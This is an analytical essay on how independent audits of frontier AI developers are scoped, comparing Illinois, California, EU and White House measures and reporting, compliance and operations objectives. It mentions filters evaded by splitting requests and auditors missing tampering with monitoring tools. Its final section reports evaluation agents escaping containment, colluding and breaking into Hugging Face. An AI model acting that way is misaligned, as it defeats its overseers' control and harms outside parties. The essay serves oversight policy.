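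One item in the framework comes closer to operations by requiring the developer to describe its approach to using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risk and the "effectiveness of mitigations". In the report it publishes with each model, the developer must also state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. But the Act sets no minimum for their involvement, and their work is separate from the annual audit.

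### Gaps in the Illinois wording

The auditor's report must include "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls". The Act does not define internal controls or specify their objective. Without a stated objective, the auditor cannot judge whether a control is effective.

In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) take the phrase to mean controls for complying with the Act. This is the more natural reading, because the audit is a compliance audit and the auditor's recommendations must concern "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". A broader reading would cover every control that affects safety, so the auditor would also have to judge, for example, whether the filters are good enough. That would require far more technical work, and the Act contains no criteria for judging the results.

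Even on the narrow reading, the Act gives the auditor no definition of a material weakness. The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, but the Act does not specify how serious a deviation must be to count as material. It also does not require an overall opinion on the controls. An auditor could therefore report that a developer substantially complied and also describe a seriously weak control, as an auditor can for a county under the Single Audit.

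It is also unclear whether the audit covers incident reporting. A developer must tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. This duty is in Section 15, so a late report would seem to fall outside an audit of compliance with Section 10. Levi and colleagues nevertheless describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general. Section 17 offers some support for their reading, because it lets a developer follow an equivalent federal regime instead if that regime requires audits of "critical safety incident reporting" at least as strict as the Act's own. That condition makes little sense if the Act's audit does not cover such reports.

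The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the accounting profession's standards for auditing financial statements, which offer no way to judge whether a test for biological weapons knowledge was sound. But the Act also requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It does not reserve the work for accountants, which avoids one of the constraints Section 404 placed on the SEC.

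Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor receives unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The public will therefore see more of these reports than of most SOC 2 reports, though perhaps not the details of a serious weakness.

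Capitol News Illinois reported that amendments to the bill clarified the auditor's qualifications and what the audit should include, in response to concerns from several parties, including Anthropic. The House then passed the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The companies subject to the audit had a say in its contents, as companies did in 2003. The remaining gaps could cause problems for them too, because the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

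### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share much of the Illinois law's structure but do not require an outside audit. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), those two laws and parts of the European Union's AI Act generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires certain developers to publish their frameworks, report specified critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The state must also discover any breach without an auditor's help.

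In September 2026 California added two laws about auditors. SB 813 lets the state recognise "independent verification organizations" under a voluntary scheme. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may work in the field. Both laws use the term "covered AI audit". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that this is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law, so its objective is compliance. Companies are not required to commission such an audit, but having one may reduce their legal liability if their AI causes harm.

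An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. "Minimum compliance standards" would have been used to determine whether a system met California's legal requirements, and "advanced safety standards" to determine whether it substantially exceeded them and reflected emerging best practice. The definition of a covered AI audit in the final laws matches only the minimum compliance standards.

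Some of California's many AI laws have nothing to do with catastrophes. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* mentions laws on watermarking, deepfakes and children's online safety. A company could truthfully advertise a covered AI audit that had examined only its watermarks. AB 1405 partly addresses this by requiring every audit report to state its scope and objectives, which the Section 404 opinion on Wells Fargo did not do in plain terms.

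Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the business software industry's trade association opposed both bills, arguing that California would set up its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations on site at frontier AI companies. Depending on what their staff did there, the checks could cover the safeguards themselves as well as legal compliance.

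Developers of the most capable AI models can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. The regulator can then check the company's compliance with these criteria, some of which come from outside the company. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the models, with exceptions such as when a model is about as safe as one already assessed. These tests concern operations. An evaluator who finds that a model gives dangerous help has learned something about the risk, but has not audited the developer's controls or its compliance with the code.

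### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary accord that carries no penalties. It sets out four "layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces their text.

1. Each company will have internal controls to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
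2. An internal team will make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee this work and receive the auditors' and evaluators' reports.

This comes closer to an operations objective than anything in the Illinois audit, because the outsider examines controls meant to stop models from doing harm. But "as intended" leaves open whose intention counts and whether the intention was good enough. If the invented developer designed its filters to read only English, they would be operating as intended even when they missed a request in Finnish for help with a weapon.

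Under the SEC's rules, management has to test both the design and the operation of its financial reporting controls. The accord's third layer clearly covers operation, but it covers design only if the assessor reads its wording broadly. A broad reading has some basis, because the accord opens by calling for controls that ensure a company's *technology* "behaves as intended". An assessor could reason that a filter that misses Finnish does not ensure this. A developer that wanted a narrower assessment could point to the wording of the third layer.

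The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also unclear, since the two may do quite different work. An auditor might examine who approved a release and whether the monitoring software was switched on, while an evaluator might spend weeks trying to make the model misbehave. The accord lets a company choose either. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test and does not say who will do the work. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may answer some of these questions.

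Evaluators also doubt how much their tests can establish. In WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to make sure that evaluators can learn much from their results about how a model behaves outside the settings they tested. An opinion that safeguards keep risk within limits would depend on that kind of inference. COSO had a similar reservation about operations objectives that outside events can upset.

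None of the four layers mentions publication. The assessor reports to the board committee, and the public may learn nothing. The accord therefore does not cover the reporting objective, and the assessor would have no clear duty to examine a misleading safety claim that a company published. The accord also does not mention compliance with the law or with the company's framework, although a company might build its framework into its controls.

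### What companies have promised on their own

Two of the twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues had made noteworthy commitments to outside review. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, committed to annual external audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic committed to reviews of procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes. A reviewer with that scope could report that staff had completed a required test and that the right person had approved the result, without saying whether the model was safe to release. Both commitments serve the compliance objective. Most of the other companies had promised less, and seven of the twelve scored zero even on involving internal auditors.

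A company can change the criteria for this kind of audit by rewriting its framework. Anthropic did so in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company gave up its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The study had scored the earlier policy. An auditor who tests compliance with the new policy has no reason to ask about a pause that the old one would have required. Illinois will allow such changes if the developer publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days, so readers will at least be able to see what the auditor no longer tests.

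In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators within it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, the news agency ANI reported. Working inside a company can let evaluators see much more than a visitor with a list of documents would, but the pledge as reported does not specify whether they would check that staff follow procedures or try to defeat the safeguards. WUSF notes that without uniform rules, evaluators face potential conflicts of interest and an imbalance of power with the companies they assess.

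OpenAI has since described its internal reviews in more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November. The company says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. At each stage OpenAI considers whether its "combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". This is an operations question, and it concerns the design of the protections as well as how they function day to day. OpenAI answers the question itself. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a board committee, but the word "may" lets the company decide when that happens.

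### The duties sorted by objective

| Duty or commitment | Are safety statements true? (reporting) | Did the developer follow its framework and the law? (compliance) | Do safeguards keep risk within limits? (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Yes, except for reasonable mistakes made in good faith | Yes, for Section 10; unclear for incident reports | No limit set; unclear how far "internal controls" extends |
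| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No audit | No audit | No audit |
| California "covered AI audits" | Only where state law makes truthfulness a duty | Yes, if the company commissions one | Only where state law requires the safeguard |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office receives the framework | The AI Office can check it | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |
| White House accord | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Partly: whether controls operate "as intended" |
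| G42's commitment | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's reviews, in the 2025 study | No | Yes, for procedures | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Suppose someone got past the invented developer's filters by splitting a request into harmless parts, even though staff had followed the framework and the published figure of 97% was correct for the requests tested. An Illinois auditor could properly have reported substantial compliance the month before, and an audit like G42's would have reached the same result. An assessor under the accord might have found the weakness, but could also have stopped after confirming that the filters were running. An evaluator under the EU code would have had the best chance of finding it, provided someone thought to test split requests.

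## Choosing the objective for an audit of an AI developer's safety processes

Congress and the SEC fixed the objective of the Section 404 audit before any auditor began the work. The Illinois Act and the White House accord leave part of that choice open, so a regulator, a standards body or a developer's own board will have to complete it. Doing so takes six decisions, each of which depends on the earlier ones:

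1. Name the user of the opinion.
2. State one objective.
3. Find criteria for that objective.
4. Define a material failure.
5. Decide which controls come in.
6. Say in the audit report what the auditor did not examine.

The users of a Section 404 audit are investors, but an audit of an AI developer could have very different users. A hospital about to buy a model wants to know whether the seller's claims about it are true, and a state attorney general wants to know whether the developer has obeyed the law. Someone who never uses the model but could die in an attack it makes easier has an interest in whether the safeguards work.

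The objective of an audit depends on what the users of its report need to know. An auditor can serve users with different needs, but should then give a separate opinion on each objective, as a county's auditor does for its financial statements and its federal grants. A single verdict that a developer is "safe" would not show which objectives it had met.

Criteria are the standard the auditor measures against, and the definition of a material failure determines how bad a shortfall must be to change the auditor's opinion. Both should be set before anyone sees the results, because a developer that has just fallen short has a strong incentive to argue that the shortfall is minor. The auditor can then work backwards from the material failure to the controls that could prevent or detect it, as in a Section 404 audit.

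The last decision protects readers from assuming, as Wells Fargo's critics did, that an opinion covers more than it does.

### The January 2026 proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has since founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that argues for outside audits (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*).

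The plan covers four categories of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, such as a system that permanently deletes important files;
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model;
- harm that arises from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence on it.

In each category, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. In COSO's terms, verifying claims serves the reporting objective, and checking practices against policies and regulations serves the compliance objective. Comparing them with best practices comes closer to the operations objective, since it concerns how good the safeguards are. The plan therefore covers all three objectives, but it also allows individual audits to focus on particular areas, so anyone who commissions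 an audit still has to choose its focus.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might examine a well-behaved public chatbot while a riskier model runs inside the company. Engineers might loosen a filter the week after the auditor tested it. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company with a secure public service may also guard the model itself poorly, so that a thief could run it without filters.

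*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) divides the possible scope of an internal audit into controls over models, systems and governance. It finds that audits of models give the most direct insight into dangerous capabilities. The January proposal adds computing hardware, because an auditor who doesn't know how a company is using its chips could miss an entire model.

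Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; limited internal information | Intentional concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
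| AAL-2 | Months | A partial view of the models' internals; safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | A full view of all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
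| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. It lists a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, among the first AAL-1 audits.

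A higher assurance level does not change the objective. One of the proposal's sample conclusions for AAL-1 is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, which concerns operations. A sample conclusion for AAL-2 is that the auditor reproduced the company's own evaluations and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure, which concerns reporting and compliance. Even if an auditor spent years inside a developer and established almost beyond doubt that its staff had followed a weak framework, that finding would not make the framework stronger.

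The proposal is least complete on criteria and materiality. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no criteria for auditing these systems are universally accepted or sufficiently detailed, and that current laws contain few substantive safety standards. There is also no agreement on how large a change in a system should trigger a new audit. The SEC had a much easier task in 2003 because COSO had published its framework eleven years earlier.

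The proposal is more specific on the sixth decision. The audit report would list any exclusions and give the reason for each, such as a lack of resources, irrelevance or a refusal of access. Readers should treat these reasons differently, because skipping a risk that does not apply to the developer does little harm, but an auditor whom the developer kept out of its testing environment may have missed the main danger. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason.

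### Who writes the standards and who pays

Critics of AI auditing have focused on its independence. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025), written before the January proposal, argues that external audits need credible standards, and that industry-led standards and audits are not credible. It also warns that internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing", which gives an appearance of safety without the substance.

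The proposal partly addresses this objection. It recommends a nonprofit body like the PCAOB to oversee auditors, with government approval of its standards and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries. Until such a body exists, though, auditors would have to rely on a mixture of regulations, industry practice, companies' commitments and experts' views, much of it written by developers.

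AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to how developers would pay for oversight under schemes in which a government licenses private organisations to certify them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to retain such organisations, and Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five of them. Developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, who might then hesitate to fail a client. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own money on their judgement.

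The same criticism applies to the January proposal wherever a developer pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues largely accept it. They say that the fee should never depend on the result, but that an auditor may still hope for repeat business. They also say that the field should make progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026.

Compulsory insurance would give the assessor a better incentive, but it would also make the insurer the user of the assessment, and an insurer cares about the losses it has agreed to cover. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million has no direct financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion accident from a $100 billion one. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that insurance suits the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models, as opposed to the ordinary risks of using them.

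### Reporting as the objective

An audit of a developer's published safety claims would be the closest equivalent to Section 404. The auditor would check whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the controls behind them are reliable. If the developer claims its filters blocked 97% of dangerous requests, the auditor can repeat the test and look for unfavourable results the developer left out. Nobody has to agree first on how much risk is acceptable. The auditor's opinion would be useful to a hospital or an investor that has to rely on the developer's figures.

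The weakness is that the developer decides what to claim. Accounting rules require a company to record its debts, but far fewer rules determine what goes into a safety report. A developer could reduce what the audit checks, without anyone restricting its scope, by replacing "our filters blocked 97% of dangerous requests" with "we use industry-leading safeguards", which an auditor can hardly test.

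Accurate reporting also does not make a bad result acceptable. If the filters blocked only 60% of the requests and the developer published that figure, the auditor would not object. Publicity might force the developer to improve, as it does when a company reports a large loss. But this would require customers to understand the figure and be able to switch to another developer, and people who are not customers would have no such choice.

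A regulator could reduce both problems by prescribing the figures that every developer must publish and the tests used to produce them. The auditor would then have something definite to check, and customers could compare developers.

### Compliance as the objective

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which assesses whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. Compliance is easier to check than adequacy because an auditor can look up the date of a test, the date of the release and the name of the person who approved it.

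Homewood and colleagues describe three methods. In one, the reviewer grades each promise in the framework directly, which is cheap but leaves vague promises open to interpretation. In another, the company turns each promise into an objective with specific controls, and the reviewer tests a random selection of those controls. In their example, the objective is that a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough, should stay accurate after release. Its five controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release.

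The answers would be clear, but they might not show that the objective had been met. Two people could monitor the safety case, attend every meeting and still fail to notice that a new feature had made it wrong. An auditor who wanted to know whether the safety case was accurate would have to check it against the model.

The third method grades the maturity of a company's processes on a five-level scale. Homewood and colleagues illustrate it with a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At the third level, a common target, the company has a fully described process, follows it consistently and uses the forecasts in its decisions. It doesn't have to track whether the forecasts are accurate until the fourth level, so it could reach the third with poor forecasts.

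The more serious weakness is that the developer writes the standard. According to The Decoder, Brundage told Fortune that AI companies "kind of write their own rules". Companies can also loosen those rules, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific between versions, without a published explanation. Several companies also measure acceptable risk against what their competitors do, so if one relaxes its safeguards, the others can follow and still comply.

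One fairly simple remedy, which Homewood and colleagues suggest, is to replace optional wording with "if-then" commitments, so that a company that "may" consult outside experts would state when it must. Another is for the auditor to compare each framework with the previous year's and list what has become weaker. A developer could still loosen its standard, but a clean opinion would no longer conceal the change. A legislature can go further and write part of the standard itself. Illinois, whose law Cooley describes as a move from transparency to verification, has so far mostly left the content of the framework to the developer.

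### Operations as the objective

The public mainly wants to know whether the safeguards work. A person hurt in an attack gains little from knowing that the developer reported its filters' weaknesses accurately and approved the release properly. If the audit opinion is for the public, operations is the natural objective.

But an auditor can't decide whether safeguards keep risk within acceptable limits until someone has set those limits. Stelling and colleagues describe how a developer could set a usable limit. The developer first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then links a measure of danger to a measure of protection. For example, if a model passes a certain test of biological knowledge, its filters must stop 99% of attempts to misuse it. An auditor can test whether the filters meet the 99% threshold. Whether 99% is enough depends on assumptions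 about how an attack might happen, and experts may disagree about those assumptions.

*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* points out that developers view risks differently and do not measure them in a standard way, which makes audits hard to compare. Anka Reuel of Stanford University, who co-wrote the January proposal, told NPR that results also become more variable as an evaluation widens from one model to a whole system or several interacting agents. The proposal's argument for examining the whole company is sound, but the wider examination will be harder to interpret.

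COSO's distinction between departure times and equipment servicing suggests a way to narrow the objective. An auditor cannot give reasonable assurance that nobody will ever use a model to build a weapon, because that depends on people outside the company. An auditor could give an opinion on whether a filter stops at least 99% of a specified set of attacks. This would still be an operations opinion, because it concerns how well the safeguard performs. It would not cover attacks outside the set, so an independent body would have to keep adding new ones.

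The limit should also come from outside the developer. In the licensing schemes that AI Frontiers criticises, the state sets the safety outcomes and private organisations check whether developers achieve them. The essay objects to who pays those organisations, but the roles could stay the same if someone else paid. An outcome may also stay useful for longer than a list of required safeguards. National Law Review warns that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete.

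### The objectives compared

| | Reporting | Compliance | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most natural user | Customers and investors who rely on the developer's claims | Regulators and the developer's board | The public |
| Criteria | Published claims, preferably with figures and test methods | The law and the developer's framework | A limit on risk, preferably set by someone else |
| A possible definition of material failure | A reasonable possibility that a claim is wrong enough to change a user's decision | A reasonable possibility of a breach that defeats the purpose of a rule | A reasonable possibility that the risk exceeds the limit |
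| Left out | Whether the truth is acceptable, and anything the developer has not claimed | Whether the rules are strict enough | False claims and broken rules that do not affect the risk |

The definitions of material failure adapt the wording of Section 404, which covers what could go wrong as well as what has. A developer has a material failure in reporting if its only test engineer can change the results without anyone noticing, even if the engineer has reported every result honestly so far.

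The objective also affects who can do the audit. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms highly on compliance reviews but low on knowledge of advanced AI. They rate specialist evaluators such as METR the other way round. An accounting firm could therefore lead a compliance audit with some technical help, while an operations audit would need people who know how to attack a model.

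### Using published claims to bring safeguards in

The Section 404 rule for controls with more than one objective suggests that an AI audit could cover reporting and some operations. A Section 404 audit covers a fence around inventory if the fence's failure could make the inventory figure materially wrong. By analogy, an AI audit would cover a safeguard if its failure could make a published safety claim materially false. None of the Illinois Act, the White House accord or the January proposal contains this rule, and there is no record of its use in AI audits to support it.

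The auditor would start with the published claims, much as a financial auditor starts with the accounts, and ask what could make each one false. If a developer claims that its filter stops at least 99% of a standard set of attacks, the audit covers the filter and the controls over changes to it, because an engineer who loosens the filter can make the claim false within a day. If the developer claims only that it tests every model before release, the auditor needs the test records but does not need to assess the filter's strength.

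A claim would be materially false if the truth would change what a reasonable user decides. If a developer claims that its filter stops 99% of attacks, one that actually stops 98.9% is about as good for most users. A filter that stops only 97% lets through three times as many attacks as the developer claimed, and a hospital might well choose another product.

This scope has two advantages over a compliance audit. The auditor has to test whether safeguards work, at least where the developer has claimed that they do, and a loosely worded framework does not make the test easier. It also avoids the main difficulty of an operations audit, because the auditor can use the figure in the developer's claim instead of a general limit on risk.

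An audit of the developer's public safety claims would also have some of the gaps of Section 404. A financial auditor can ignore a weak fence around a warehouse if a reliable stock count will correct the accounts after a theft. Similarly, an AI auditor could ignore a weak filter if the developer tests it every day and promptly publishes the true figure for its performance, because the published claim would still be accurate. The audit would also exclude any safeguard the developer never mentions, even if many lives depended on it.

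A combined scope would therefore need a list of claims that every developer must make, because otherwise a developer could narrow its audit by publishing less. A regulator might require every developer to publish how often a standard set of attacks gets past its safeguards, how it isolates models during dangerous tests, and who can switch those protections off. The audit would then cover the safeguards behind each of these disclosures.

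### Twelve deployments and three opinions

A hypothetical developer releases 12 AI products in a year and protects all of them with the same filter. Its framework requires staff to test the filter before each deployment and publish the result, but sets no minimum score. Staff run all 12 tests on time, with 10,000 attacks in each, and 300 get through every time. The developer publishes the correct figure of 3%. A public body has recommended that no more than 1% should get through, but no law or promise binds the developer to that limit.

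| Objective | What the auditor finds | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The published figure of 3% is correct for all 12 deployments | Favourable |
| Compliance | Staff ran and published all 12 tests as the framework required | Favourable |
| Operations | The filter lets through 3% of attacks against a limit of 1% | Adverse |

All three opinions would be right. If people make 50,000 such attacks in a year, about 1,500 will succeed, whereas the limit would allow 500. An audit with the combined scope would test the filter, find that the published 3% was true, and also give a favourable opinion.

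The result depends heavily on where the 1% figure appears. If the framework had made it a condition of release, the developer would have broken its own rule 12 times, and the compliance opinion would be adverse too. If the developer had advertised that its filter stopped 99% of attacks, the reporting opinion would be adverse. A legal limit would turn this operations question into a compliance question, which is one reason a legislature that wants stronger safeguards may not need a separate operations audit for every risk.

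A perfect record over 12 deployments also provides less assurance about the future than it seems to. The auditor checked every deployment, so there is no doubt about the past year. But suppose each deployment independently has the same chance, *p*, of a missed test. The chance of 12 deployments without a miss is then (1 − *p*)¹², which falls to 5% when *p* is about 22%. A clean record of 12 therefore leaves a 95% upper bound of about 22% on the true failure rate. With 60 deployments and no failures, the bound would be about 5%.

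The same arithmetic matters more for an operations auditor, who can only sample the possible attacks. If the filter really lets through 3% of attacks, an auditor who tries 12 independent attacks has a 69% chance of seeing none succeed. With 60 attacks, the chance falls to 16%. To support the 1% limit with 95% confidence, the auditor would need to try 299 attacks and see none succeed.

Real trials are seldom independent. The same staff and software handle every deployment, so one mistake can affect them all. Attackers share methods that work. Testing 299 slightly reworded versions of one attack also provides much less evidence than testing 299 different ones. The calculated bounds are best treated as the most a clean record could establish.

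### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published that August, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that hundreds had joined the attack.

An operations audit had the best chance of finding the weakness beforehand. The auditor would have had to treat the test environment as a safeguard and try to break out of it, preferably with agents as capable as those OpenAI planned to use. Checking that the isolation software was on would probably not have been enough, nor would testing with a single agent if the danger came from several working together.

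A compliance audit could have found the isolation problem if a law or OpenAI's own rules had required staff to test the isolation and they had skipped the test. If staff had followed a rule that was too weak, the auditor would have had nothing to report. A reporting audit could have helped only if OpenAI had published a claim about how it contained agents during evaluations. Under the combined scope, such a claim would have brought the isolation controls into the audit.

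The choice of systems to audit mattered as much as the objective. The agents were taking part in an internal evaluation, so an audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the environment, whatever its objective. Brundage and colleagues had warned in January against limiting audits to public products. Even a company-wide operations audit might have failed, because someone would have had to think of testing for this kind of escape before it happened, which is much harder than seeing the need afterwards.

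An operations auditor would also face the danger that OpenAI faced. The break-in happened during a test of what the agents could do, and an auditor who runs similar tests needs an environment that can contain capable models.
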